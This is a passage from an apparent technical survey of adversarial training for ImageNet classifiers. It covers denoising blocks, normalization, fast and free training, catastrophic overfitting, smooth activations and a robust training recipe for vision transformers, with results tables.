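Adversarial logit pairing had reached 27.9% on Inception v3 under attacks of up to 10 steps. The plain ResNet-152 scored 24.6 points higher, and the denoising blocks added another 3.2. Part of the 24.6-point gain comes from the bigger network, but a plain ResNet-101 reached 49.7%, against the 30.2% that Kannan and colleagues reported for the same architecture. Their figure is the lowest over several attacks, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the gap is still much too large for the blocks to account for most of the improvement.

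Xie, Wu and colleagues tested whether the blocks helped only by making the network larger. They tried a "null" block containing just the 1×1 convolution, and four ordinary residual blocks. Both did worse under white-box attacks than every denoising version, including simple mean and median filters over 3×3 neighborhoods. Some of those filters have exactly as many parameters as the null block, so size alone does not explain the gain. The blocks made no clear difference in normally trained networks, where clean accuracy was 79.08% with them and 78.91% without.

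The averaging needed both the 1×1 convolution and the residual connection. Without the convolution, accuracy fell to 52.1% at 10 steps and 36.8% at 100, below the plain network's. Without the residual connection, the training loss never came down.

### Black-box attacks and the 2018 contest

The case for denoising is weaker under black-box attacks. The researchers took the five best attacks from a 2017 contest, doubled the perturbation limit to 32/255, and counted an image as correct only if the network classified all five attacked versions correctly. The plain ResNet-152 scored 43.1%, the null block 44.1%, and the local filters between 43.6% and 44.4%, so local filtering gained almost nothing over the null block. The non-local blocks scored 46.4%, and 49.5% when one was added after every residual block. They may have helped because they combine information from the whole image, and the experiments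 do not separate that effect from noise removal.

The 2018 Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD) used the same budget and the same all-or-nothing rule, with 48 attacks unknown to the defenders and a secret set of images similar to ImageNet. According to its organizer, GeekPwn (2018), the joint Facebook and Johns Hopkins team won the defense track ahead of a team from Tsinghua University. The winning network classified 50.6% of the images correctly, the runner-up 40.8%, and every other entry less than 10%.

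The contest winner was a ResNeXt-101, a ResNet variant that splits its convolutions into parallel groups, with a denoising block after every residual block. Its accuracy under a 100-step white-box attack with perturbations of up to 16/255 was 40.4%, about 5 percentage points below that of the ResNet-152 with four denoising blocks. The winner's training settings were slightly different, so the additional blocks may not explain the gap, but the contest result is still weak evidence of white-box robustness.

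### Untargeted attacks and AutoAttack

All the white-box tests so far used targeted attacks, which push each image toward one randomly chosen wrong class. Untargeted attacks are a harder test because they succeed if the model predicts any wrong class.

In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) ran a strong untargeted attack on the published networks, using 1,000 images. The denoising network's accuracy fell to 7.5% at 16/255. They suspected that this budget is too large, because the attacked images seemed to contain parts of objects from other classes. They also retrained both architectures at 4/255 with 30-step PGD. Later, Liu and colleagues tested the original denoising network with AutoAttack at 4/255, also on 1,000 images, and compared it with a plain ResNet-152 of their own.

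| Test | Attack and test budget | Training budget | Plain (%) | Denoising (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie, Wu and colleagues | Targeted, 2,000 steps, 16/255 | 16/255 for both | 39.2 | 42.6 |
| Qin and colleagues | Untargeted, 16/255 | 16/255 for both | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| Qin and colleagues | Untargeted, 4/255 | 4/255 for both | 39.7 | 38.9 |
| Liu and colleagues | AutoAttack, 4/255 | 4/255 plain, 16/255 denoising | 46.7 | 41.0 |

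The comparison in the last row mostly measures how close the perturbation budget each network was trained with was to the test budget, so it does not show that the blocks do harm. The denoising network was trained to resist perturbations four times as large as the test allowed, which lowers accuracy on images with little or no perturbation. Its clean accuracy in the same test was 67.0%, against 72.4% for the plain network, a difference almost as large as the one under AutoAttack. At 8/255, the denoising network was more accurate than the plain one.

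The two networks retrained by Qin and colleagues provide the fairest test of the denoising blocks at 4/255, and the blocks gave no benefit in that test. At both budgets, the networks differ by only about a point on 1,000 images, which is too little to rank them.

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) reported a more favorable result in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*. The denoising network was the most robust of eight ImageNet models under untargeted white-box attacks. They attributed this to its PGD training. The other seven models did not include a plain ResNet with the same training, so the benchmark does not show whether the denoising blocks improved robustness.

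### Batch normalization

In 2019, Xie and Yuille examined which parts of the training recipe mattered for a ResNet-152 without denoising blocks. They found that including clean images in the training batches reduced robustness, and they blamed batch normalization. In their networks, adversarial images produced larger means and variances than clean ones. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) reported a similar mismatch between two smaller ResNets, one trained on clean ImageNet images and the other on adversarial ones.

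Xie and Yuille tried two remedies. The first used separate batch-normalization layers for clean and adversarial images but shared all the convolutional filters. The second used group normalization, which computes statistics within each image and so never mixes the two kinds. All networks in the table trained with 30-step PGD at 16/255, and the test attacks were targeted.

| Training images | Normalization | Clean (%) | 10 steps (%) | 2,000 steps (%) |
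|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and adversarial | Shared batch normalization | 78.0 | 56.2 | 20.9 |
| Adversarial only | Batch normalization | 62.3 | 52.5 | 39.2 |
| Clean and adversarial | Separate, tested with the adversarial set | 64.4 | 51.8 | 38.3 |
| Clean and adversarial | Group normalization | 67.5 | 52.1 | 39.0 |
| Adversarial only | Batch normalization, fixed statistics in the last 10 epochs | 62.1 | 52.4 | 42.2 |

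The first network looks like the best of the five under 10 attack steps but is by far the worst under 2,000. Both remedies recovered nearly all the lost robustness, and group normalization also gave the best clean accuracy among the robust networks.

With separate layers for clean and adversarial images, the same network reached 79.3% accuracy on clean images when it used the clean layers. It cannot achieve both results at once because it receives no indication of whether an image is clean or adversarial.

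Batch statistics are probably only part of the explanation. Batch normalization also applies a learned scale and offset to each channel, and separate layers duplicate these along with the statistics. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) shared the statistics, separated only the scale and offset, and still obtained high clean and robust accuracy, so training on both kinds of image doesn't require separate statistics. The problem also depends on the perturbation budget. At 8/255, Xie and Yuille could include clean images with ordinary batch normalization and still get a network that withstood strong attacks, so the problem probably matters less at the later standard of 4/255.

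The table's last row shows the effect of fixing a different mismatch. Batch normalization uses the current batch's statistics during training but stored averages at test time. The two normally converge, but the variances of some channels had not converged in adversarial training. Using the stored averages for the last 10 epochs of training raised accuracy by 3.0 points, nearly as much as the denoising blocks had, without extra computation.

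### Deeper networks and shorter training attacks

Xie and Yuille then made the network deeper, keeping the fixed statistics in the last 10 epochs. Accuracy under the 2,000-step attack rose from 42.2% for ResNet-152 to 44.6% for ResNet-338 and 46.7% for ResNet-638. In normal training, going from 152 to 338 layers improved clean accuracy by only 0.5 points. Xie and Yuille concluded that networks considered deep for ordinary classification are still too small for adversarial images. Like the gains from normalization, these gains were measured under targeted attacks at 16/255. At the same perturbation size, the untargeted attack of Qin and colleagues had reduced the plain ResNet-152 to 6.3% accuracy. It is unknown how much of the gains would remain under an untargeted attack.

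The number of attack steps in training mattered less than the 2018 recipe implied when the network trained only on adversarial images. Cutting the training attack from 30 steps to 5 lowered accuracy under the 2,000-step attack from 39.2% to 35.9% and raised clean accuracy from 62.3% to 67.0%. When the batches also included clean images and both kinds shared batch normalization, the same cut lowered accuracy under attack from 20.9% to zero. A 5-step attack needs 6 forward-backward passes per update instead of 31, so the adversarial-only network kept most of its robustness with about a fifth of the computation.

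## Cheaper attacks and smooth activations on ResNet-50, 2019 to 2020

Xie, Wu and colleagues trained their denoising networks on 128 GPUs, far more than most research groups could use. In 2019 and 2020, two methods cut adversarial training on ImageNet to about two days and then to 12 hours on one machine with four GPUs. Both use a ResNet-50, untargeted attacks and budgets of 2/255 or 4/255 instead of the earlier 16/255. Over the same period, researchers also released the networks that became the standard baselines, and found that changing the activation function could improve robustness without extra computation.

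### Free adversarial training

PGD training computes the gradients for the pixels and for the weights in separate backward passes. A single backward pass can supply both, and Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, built a training method on this fact. For a batch of images x with a current perturbation δ, it works as follows:

1. Run one forward and one backward pass on x + δ, and keep the gradients for both the weights and the pixels.
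2. Update the weights with the weight gradient.
3. Update the perturbation with the pixel gradient, by adding ε·sign(∇ₓL) to δ and clipping the result to the range from −ε to ε.
4. Repeat on the same batch until it has had m passes, then carry δ over as the starting perturbation for the next batch.

Replaying each batch m times gives the perturbation several updates, as PGD would, but the weights also change at every step. To keep total compute the same as in normal training, Shafahi and colleagues divided the number of epochs by m. With m = 4, a run that uses the compute of 92 normal epochs goes through the dataset 23 times.

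Replay trains the network on the same images several times in a row, so the network may forget what it learned from other images. The table shows accuracy in percent for ResNet-50s trained and tested at 2/255.

| Training | Clean | 100-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 76.0 | 0.04 |
| Free, m = 2 | 71.2 | 36.3 |
| Free, m = 4 | 64.4 | 43.4 |
| Free, m = 6 | 60.6 | 41.9 |
| Free, m = 8 | 58.1 | 40.0 |

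Clean accuracy falls steadily as m grows, while robust accuracy peaks at m = 4. Each network took about 50 hours to train on four Nvidia P100 GPUs.

Shafahi and colleagues compared free training with ordinary 2-step PGD training at 4/255. The free ResNet-50 reached 60.2% clean accuracy and 31.8% under 100-step PGD. The PGD-trained ResNet-50 reached 64.1% and 36.3%, but took 174 hours to train instead of 50. Free training therefore doesn't match PGD training on the same network, but a larger network can make up the difference. A free ResNet-152 reached 64.4% and 36.0% in about 2.4 times the free ResNet-50's training time, compared with 3.5 times for the PGD-trained ResNet-50.

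### Fast adversarial training from a random start

Free training starts each batch from a perturbation computed for different images. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, saw little reason for that particular starting point to help, and suspected that any starting point other than zero would do. They went back to single-step FGSM and added a random start:

$$\delta_0\sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon),\qquad \delta=\mathrm{clip}\big(\delta_0+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta_0,y)),\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon\big)$$

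The step size α is 1.25ε, where ε is the most a pixel value may change. If ε is 4 levels, the step is 5. Suppose a red value is 120 and increasing it raises the loss. From a random start of 121, the step takes it to 126, and clipping brings it back to 124, the highest value allowed. From a random start of 117, the step takes it to 122, which needs no clipping.

Tramèr and colleagues had also tried a random start, without success against PGD. Their version changed each pixel value by −ε, 0 or +ε, so training never included changes in between. Wong and colleagues compared the old and new versions on handwritten digits, over ten runs each. The old version averaged 34.6% accuracy under PGD, with a standard deviation of 36.1 points between runs. The new version averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points.

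Each update takes twice as much computation as in free training, so the speedup comes from a shorter schedule. Wong and colleagues trained for only 15 epochs, using techniques from DAWNBench, a competition for fast training. They raised the learning rate linearly from zero to a maximum and then lowered it again, ran part of the arithmetic at 16-bit precision, and exempted the batch-normalization layers from weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They also increased the image size during training, using images resized to 160 pixels for 6 epochs, 352 pixels for the next 6, and the entire image for the last 3. These phases took 2.0, 5.3 and 4.8 hours on four Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti GPUs.

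The table compares this recipe with free training at m = 4, which Wong and colleagues reran on their own machines. The attack is 50-step PGD with 10 random restarts, and accuracy is in percent.

| Training | Budget | Clean | Under attack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2/255 | 60.9 | 43.4 | 12.1 |
| Free | 2/255 | 64.4 | 43.3 | 52.2 |
| Fast | 4/255 | 55.5 | 30.2 | 12.1 |
| Free | 4/255 | 60.4 | 31.1 | 52.2 |

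Fast training matched free training's robust accuracy to within a point but lost 3.5 to 5 points of clean accuracy. A small part of its speed advantage came from 16-bit arithmetic, which alone would cut free training to 38.8 hours. When Wong and colleagues gave free training the whole fast schedule and the same compute, it reached only 27.8% robust accuracy at 4/255. They had not tuned the schedule for free training and did not conclude that the two were incompatible.

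AutoAttack gives a lower figure for the fast network. *RobustBench* lists it at 26.2% at 4/255, about 4 points below the PGD result.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues also gave the name "catastrophic overfitting" to the failure behind single-step training's bad reputation. A network that was becoming robust loses all of its accuracy under PGD within a couple of epochs, even on its training images, while its accuracy under FGSM rises. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a CIFAR-10 run at 8/255 in which the collapse came around epoch 13. The network overfits to FGSM, the weaker attack, rather than to the training images as in ordinary overfitting, so a rising FGSM score can hide the problem.

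Small changes to the training attack can determine whether the collapse happens. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Wong and colleagues obtained 46.1% accuracy under PGD when they trained with a random start and a step of 10/255. Accuracy was 0% when they started from zero with a step of 8/255, or kept the random start but used a step of 16/255. A step as large as 16/255 pushes every pixel value to the edge of its allowed range, and they suggested that the network then learns to resist only those extreme values. Consistent with this, PGD attacks on a collapsed network tended to find perturbations further inside the range than attacks on a network that had not collapsed.

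Detecting a collapse takes little compute. At the end of each epoch, the training program runs a 5-step PGD attack on one batch of training images. If accuracy on that batch suddenly drops, the program stops training and keeps the last good weights. This brought the two failed CIFAR-10 runs up to 38.9% and 40.4%, still below a run that never collapsed.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that the random start does not prevent the collapse at larger budgets. At 16/255, FGSM training with a random start gave 22.2% accuracy under PGD, against 30.7% for training with 10-step PGD. The paper attributes the benefit of the random start to shorter perturbations rather than more varied ones. Plain FGSM moves every value by the full ε, whereas a random start leaves many values inside the range, which shortens the whole perturbation. A single gradient step treats the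 loss as linear, and that approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with the results of de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), who avoided the collapse at large budgets in *Make Some Noise* by using stronger noise and not clipping the result, which makes perturbations longer. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, found that fitting images with large gradients was more likely to trigger the collapse. Giving those images smaller steps raised robust accuracy on ImageNet as well as on CIFAR-10. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, induced the collapse by modifying the training images, but described its mechanisms as still poorly understood. *SORA* (2026) still includes FGSM training as a baseline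 for judging whether newer methods overcome the problem.

Most of this evidence comes from CIFAR-10, where the usual budget is 8/255. On ImageNet, the fast ResNet-50s did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255. The smaller budgets probably help, since the random start fails mainly at large budgets.

### Local linearity regularization

Qin and colleagues had met the same failure in 2019, before it had a name. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with one or two PGD steps had 0% accuracy under their strongest attack. Four steps gave 45.9%, and sixteen gave only 46.1%. The failed networks had a loss that curved sharply around each image, so they measured how far the loss departs from a straight line within the budget:

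$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta^{T}\nabla_x L(x)\big|$$

This quantity was about 100 times larger after training with one or two steps than after training with four or more. It also limits the damage an attack can do, because for every allowed δ

$$|L(x+\delta)-L(x)|\le|\delta^{T}\nabla_x L(x)|+\gamma(\varepsilon,x)$$

If both terms on the right are small, no perturbation within the budget can raise the loss much. Local linearity regularization therefore trains on the clean loss plus a weighted penalty on each term. It still needs an inner search for the perturbation at which the linear approximation is worst, but two steps were enough on ImageNet.

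At 4/255, a ResNet-152 trained this way had 72.7% clean accuracy and 47.0% accuracy under the group's untargeted attack, compared with 69.2% and 39.7% for their plain network trained with 30-step PGD. Training took 7 hours instead of 36, but still needed a large cluster of 128 Google TPU cores. At 16/255 the method offered no advantage, with only 51.2% clean accuracy and 6.1% under attack.

The 7-point gain at 4/255 may owe something to a weak baseline, since the plain ResNet-152 of Liu and colleagues reached 46.7% under AutoAttack.

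### The ResNet-50 and Wide-ResNet-50-2 baselines

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained several architectures with one deliberately simple recipe in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* and released all the weights. Later papers compare against these networks most often. The attack was PGD with three steps of size 2ε/3. The steps total 2ε, enough for a pixel value to cross its whole allowed range. Training started from random weights and ran for 90 epochs with batches of 512 images, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0001. The learning rate began at 0.1 and fell tenfold every 30 epochs. Training took 90 × 4 = 360 units of compute, compared with 30 for fast training.

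The table gives results in percent at 4/255. The Wide-ResNet-50-2 is as deep as a ResNet-50 but twice as wide, and has 68.9 million parameters compared with about 25 million for the ResNet-50.

| Network | Clean | AutoAttack, *RobustBench* | AutoAttack, Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 52.5 | 25.3 | not listed |
| ResNet-50 | 63.9 | 35.0 | 33.2 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 68.4 | 38.1 | 38.1 |

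The two AutoAttack scores for the ResNet-50 differ by 1.8 points, far more than randomness in the attack can explain. Singh and colleagues report 65.9% clean accuracy and 100 training epochs for that network, neither of which matches the original description, so they may have tested different weights.

ResNet-50's clean accuracy fell as the perturbation budget used in training increased, from 75.8% after normal training to 73.7% at 0.5/255, 69.1% at 2/255, 63.9% at 4/255 and 54.5% at 8/255.

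The ResNet-50 scores almost 9 points higher than the fast network of Wong and colleagues under AutoAttack on *RobustBench*. The fast recipe reduced the compute needed for experiments, but its short schedule and single attack step produced a less robust network than a longer run with three steps. The released weights are still in use. For example, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, analyzed the versions trained against ℓ2 perturbations.

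### Why ReLU weakens adversarial training

All the ResNets so far, except those of Qin and colleagues, used ReLU, the standard activation function, to transform the output of each unit. ReLU leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative values to zero, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 when the input crosses zero. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) argued that this jump harms adversarial training in particular, because adversarial training uses gradients both to build the perturbation and to update the weights.

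Consider a unit whose input is −0.01. ReLU's slope there is 0, so the attack's gradient ignores the unit, although a tiny change to the image could switch it on. At +0.01 the slope is 1. A one-step attack computes its gradient once and then moves several brightness levels away, where many units may have switched and the gradient no longer applies. The alternative in the first experiments was Parametric Softplus, a smooth curve close to ReLU:

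$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\big(1+e^{\alpha x}\big),\qquad f'(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha x}}$$

With α = 10, its slope is 0.475 at −0.01 and 0.525 at +0.01, so the gradient changes only slightly. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) gives theoretical support by showing that the loss landscape of adversarial training is craggier when the activations are not smooth.

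Xie and colleagues tested the two uses of the gradient separately on a ResNet-50. They trained for 100 epochs using one attack step from a random start, with both the perturbation limit and the step size set to 4/255. The forward pass always used ReLU, and only the backward pass used the smooth slope. They measured accuracy under attack with 200-step PGD at 4/255.

| Where the smooth slope replaced ReLU's | Clean (%) | Under attack (%) |
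|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8 | 33.0 |
| Attack only | 68.3 | 34.5 |
| Weight update only | 69.4 | 35.8 |
| Both | 68.9 | 36.9 |

In a separate test, the smooth slope made the attack stronger, lowering a normally trained ResNet-50's accuracy under one-step PGD from 16.9% to 12.9%. But using the smooth slope in the weight update helped more than using it in the attack, by 2.8 points against 1.5, so a weak inner attack is only part of the problem with ReLU.

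More training compute did little to improve the ReLU network's robust accuracy. Adding a second attack step raised it by 0.6 points. Doubling the schedule to 200 epochs lowered it by 1.8 points, though clean accuracy rose by 2.6.

### Smooth replacements for ReLU

Gains were larger when the forward pass also used a smooth function. The table shows accuracy under the same 200-step attack for ResNet-50s that differ only in their activation function.

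| Activation | Definition | Under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | x if x ≥ 0, otherwise 0 | 33.0 |
| Parametric Softplus | log(1 + e^(10x)) / 10 | 38.7 |
| SmoothReLU | x − log(αx + 1)/α if x ≥ 0, otherwise 0 | 40.3 |
| ELU | x if x ≥ 0, otherwise e^x − 1 | 41.1 |
| SILU | x · sigmoid(x) | 42.3 |

Plain Softplus and GELU, which multiplies x by the standard normal cumulative probability at x, also beat ReLU by at least 5.7 points in robust accuracy. Clean accuracy hardly changed, rising from 68.8% to 69.7% with SILU.

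Two of these functions help to isolate smoothness as the cause. Most smooth functions also differ from ReLU by giving nonzero outputs for negative inputs. Xie and colleagues designed SmoothReLU, which has a learned positive parameter α, to remove that difference, and it still gained 7.3 points over ReLU. Multiplying ELU's negative branch by 2 makes the function non-smooth by creating a jump in slope at zero, and this reduced robust accuracy from 41.1% to 33.2%, about the same as ReLU's. CELU, a variant that stays smooth under the same change, lost only 0.5 points.

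The gains do not appear to come from gradient masking. The SiLU network's accuracy leveled off as the attack took more steps, from 48.7% at 5 steps to 43.7% at 10, 42.7% at 50 and 42.3% at 200, and it fell to zero at a perturbation budget of 16/255. PGD gives a looser upper bound on robust accuracy than AutoAttack, so the 42.3% is not comparable with the 35.0% of Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50. Singh and colleagues measured 35.5% under AutoAttack for a ResNet-50 with GELU, trained with a one-step attack, from a later comparison with transformers.

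Smooth activations gave mixed results on CIFAR-10. With a ResNet-18 and AutoAttack at 8/255, Softplus gained 2.3 points over ReLU and GELU gained 0.7, but SILU and ELU did significantly worse than ReLU. Their training error was also higher than ReLU's, by 4.1 and 10.6 points respectively, so these networks had trouble fitting the data. Xie and colleagues suspected that the training settings were the cause, because adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is very sensitive to them. Singh and colleagues note that later studies confirmed the benefit of smooth activations on CIFAR-10.

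### Scaling to EfficientNet-L1

Xie and colleagues then trained larger networks with SILU. EfficientNet is a family of convolutional networks, found by automated search, whose depth, width and image resolution increase together. Robust accuracies in the table are percentages measured against PGD at 4/255.

| Network | Clean, SILU | Under attack, SILU | Under attack, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69.7 | 42.3 | 33.0 |
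| ResNet-50, 380-pixel images | 71.6 | 44.1 | 36.9 |
| ResNeXt-50, four times wider | 73.6 | 45.1 | 36.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 73.9 | 46.0 | 39.4 |
| ResNeXt-152, wider, 380-pixel images | 78.2 | 51.2 | 46.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 65.1 | 37.6 | not tested |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 79.8 | 57.0 | not tested |
| EfficientNet-L1 | 80.5 | 58.0 | not tested |
| EfficientNet-L1, improved training | 82.2 | 58.6 | not tested |

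Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation in a ResNet-50 raised robust accuracy more than tripling the depth of the ReLU network. The advantage shrank from 9.3 points to 4.9 in the largest ResNeXt. Larger images also raised robust accuracy, although they give an attacker more pixels to change.

The improved training in the last row ran for 200 epochs, reduced weight decay tenfold, averaged the weights over training and used early stopping to limit overfitting. It also used AutoAugment, a learned set of image changes, and two methods that randomly switch off units or whole layers. Together, these changes raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points and robust accuracy by 0.6 points, so nearly all of the robustness came from the architecture and the activation.

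Xie and colleagues compared the 58.6% with the previous best result, 47.0% from Qin and colleagues. The two figures come from different attacks, and Qin and colleagues used only 1,000 images, so the true gap could differ from 11.6 points. The clean accuracies are easier to compare. The adversarially trained EfficientNet-L1 scored 1.9 points below the 84.1% it reached with normal training, while the SILU ResNet-50 scored 7.1 points below a normally trained ResNet-50.

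## Light augmentation for vision transformers: the XCiT recipe of 2022

Without heavy augmentation, vision transformers overfit in normal training because they lack the built-in preference for local patterns that convolutions give a network. In adversarial training, the same augmentation made small transformers collapse or left them less robust than a ResNet-50. One group of researchers responded by strengthening the augmentation gradually. Another removed the heavy augmentation and got better results.

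### A transformer and a ResNet-50 under matched training

Several early studies reported that transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that these studies compared a ResNet-50 of about 25 million parameters with a ViT-B of 86 million, and trained the two differently. They paired the ResNet-50 with a ViT-S of 22 million parameters, which they call DeiT-S after a recipe for training transformers on ImageNet without extra data. After 100 epochs of normal training, the ResNet-50 and the ViT-S had almost the same clean accuracy, 76.9% and 76.8%. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of about a quarter of one brightness level, the transformer's accuracy was 22.1% and the ResNet-50's was 17.8%. At 4/255, both fell to zero.

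Bai and colleagues then trained both networks adversarially with one PGD step at 4/255. The ResNet-50 trained without trouble, but the ViT-S, with its usual RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix, ended with about 4% accuracy under 5-step PGD. They concluded that adding adversarial perturbations to heavily augmented images made them too hard for the network to learn from. They therefore increased the augmentation over the first 10 epochs, for example by raising RandAugment's distortion strength from 1 to 9. With this change, the ViT-S reached about 44%.

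Bai and colleagues also trained the transformer with the ResNet's settings, which leave out heavy augmentation and use stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead of AdamW, an optimizer that scales the update of each weight separately. Training was stable, but clean accuracy fell by 6.6 points to 59.9%, and accuracy under 100-step PGD fell by 8.4 points to 31.9%. They attributed the drop to overfitting without heavy augmentation and to SGD's poor handling of the uneven gradients of attention layers. Because they made both changes at once, the experiment could not show that light augmentation was harmful by itself.

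The transformer's optimizer, AdamW, made the ResNet-50's training collapse, and the transformer's heavy augmentation made it unstable. But replacing ReLU with GELU, the transformer's smooth activation function, closed the gap between the two models. The table gives accuracy in percent at 4/255.

| Network | Activation | Clean | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.8 | 32.3 | 26.4 |
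| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.4 | 40.3 | 35.5 |
| ViT-S | GELU | 66.5 | 40.3 | 35.5 |

Singh and colleagues later re-tested the two GELU networks on the 5,000 images of *RobustBench* and measured a robust accuracy of 36.6% for the ViT-S and 35.5% for the ResNet-50. This gap of about one point is not much larger than the sampling error, so the two networks are still nearly tied under the ℓ∞ attacks used in training. Under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 2, however, the ViT-S kept 41.4% accuracy and the ResNet-50 only 18.2%.

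### The XCiT architecture

Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal started from a similar failure with a newer transformer, XCiT-S12, in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022). XCiT-S12 reached 28.7% accuracy under AutoAttack when adversarially trained with the usual ViT recipe, which combines all four heavy augmentations with a weight decay of 0.05. This was about 7 points below the GELU ResNet-50, although XCiT-S12 is more accurate after normal training (82.0% against 76.0%).

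XCiT stands for cross-covariance image transformer. Ordinary self-attention compares every token with every other token, so its cost grows with the square of their number. XCiT compares channels instead:

$$\text{XCA}(Q,K,V)=V\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\hat K^{T}\hat Q}{\tau}\right)$$

Q, K and V are learned linear projections of the tokens, with one row per token. Q̂ and K̂ are Q and K scaled to unit length, and τ is a learned constant. The matrix K̂ᵀQ̂ has one entry for each pair of channels, so its size does not depend on the number of tokens, and the total computation grows only linearly with that number. Because this operation mixes channels and not patches, each block also contains two 3×3 convolutions that pass information between neighboring patches. XCiT already has a ConvStem, since it creates its tokens with four more convolutions that each halve the resolution, reducing a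 224×224 image to a 14×14 grid.

On a subset of 100 ImageNet classes, XCiT-S12 reached 54.8% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy loss. A ViT-S reached 33.3%, and CaiT-S12, an intermediate design with ordinary self-attention, reached 35.8%. Debenedetti and colleagues credit cross-covariance attention for the difference, but XCiT also has extra convolutions that the other two lack, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the attention.

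### The search on 100 classes

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 32 models on the 100-class subset because trying many settings on all of ImageNet would have taken too much compute. Most were XCiT-N12, which has only 3 million parameters. They tested each model with 100 steps of APGD and five restarts at 4/255.

The XCiT recipe first introduced a warm-up for the perturbation budget, raising ε linearly from zero during the first epochs. Robust accuracy was 30.5% without a warm-up, 33.8% with 10 epochs, 34.9% with 20 and 34.5% with 30.

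They then tried all sixteen combinations of the four heavy augmentations, always on top of light augmentation. The table shows seven of them, with accuracy in percent.

| Heavy augmentation | Clean | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8 | 39.2 |
| Random Erasing | 67.3 | 39.2 |
| Mixup | 61.0 | 38.6 |
| RandAugment | 65.3 | 37.6 |
| CutMix | 61.6 | 36.3 |
| All four | 56.0 | 35.4 |
| CutMix, RandAugment and Random Erasing | 55.6 | 32.4 |

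Removing all four augmentations raised robust accuracy by 3.8 points and clean accuracy by more than 10. Mixup alone lowered robust accuracy only a little but clean accuracy by almost 6 points, and adding it to the other three raised robust accuracy from 32.4% to 35.4%. The subset has only 5,000 test images and each setting had one run, so differences of less than a point mean little. The difference between no heavy augmentation and Random Erasing alone was that small, and Debenedetti and colleagues chose the simpler recipe.

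Last, they tuned weight decay. A value of 0.5, ten times the usual one, gave 42.0% robust accuracy, while the other six values they tried gave between 38.7% and 40.9%. They suspect that strong weight decay helps because it replaces some of the regularization lost by removing heavy augmentation.

### The recipe on full ImageNet

The final recipe trains for 110 epochs with AdamW, batches of 512 images, light augmentation and a weight decay of 0.5. The learning rate rises to 0.0005 over the first 10 epochs and then falls along a cosine curve. The budget ε also rises over 10 epochs, not the 20 that worked best on the subset, because an epoch of full ImageNet has about ten times as many images. The attack is Wong and colleagues' method, a single FGSM step from a uniform random start. Training takes 110 × 2 = 220 units of compute, compared with 360 for the ResNets of Salman and colleagues.

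Debenedetti and colleagues added the changes to XCiT-S12 one at a time and tested each network on the *RobustBench* images:

| Recipe | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual ViT recipe | 71.7 | 28.7 | |
| + ε warm-up | 72.0 | 29.4 | 0.7 |
| + light augmentation | 71.7 | 38.8 | 9.4 |
| + weight decay of 0.5 | 72.3 | 41.8 | 3.0 |

Together, the changes raised robust accuracy by 13.1 points without lowering clean accuracy, and most of the gain came from dropping the heavy augmentation. Each change had an effect in the same direction on the small subset, but the sizes differed. The warm-up added 3.4 points on the subset and 0.7 on the full dataset, while light augmentation added 3.8 and 9.4. Putting Random Erasing back lowered robust accuracy to 40.6%.

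They also checked for gradient masking. The network's accuracy fell steadily to about zero as the test budget rose to 16/255. Of the images that the network still classified correctly after both APGD attacks at 4/255, FAB caused one to be misclassified and the gradient-free Square Attack caused none.

The recipe also helped other architectures. PoolFormer, in the table below, is a transformer-like network that replaces attention with averaging. The ℓ2 columns show networks that Debenedetti and colleagues trained and tested against ℓ2 perturbations with a budget of 3. All figures are percent accuracy under AutoAttack.

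| Network | ℓ∞, usual recipe | ℓ∞, light recipe | ℓ2, usual recipe | ℓ2, light recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | 28.7 | 41.8 | 29.4 | 39.9 |
| ViT-S | 32.7 | 37.9 | 31.1 | 36.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | collapsed | 44.4 | collapsed | 41.4 |
| PoolFormer-M12 | 34.1 | 34.7 | 32.1 | 36.0 |

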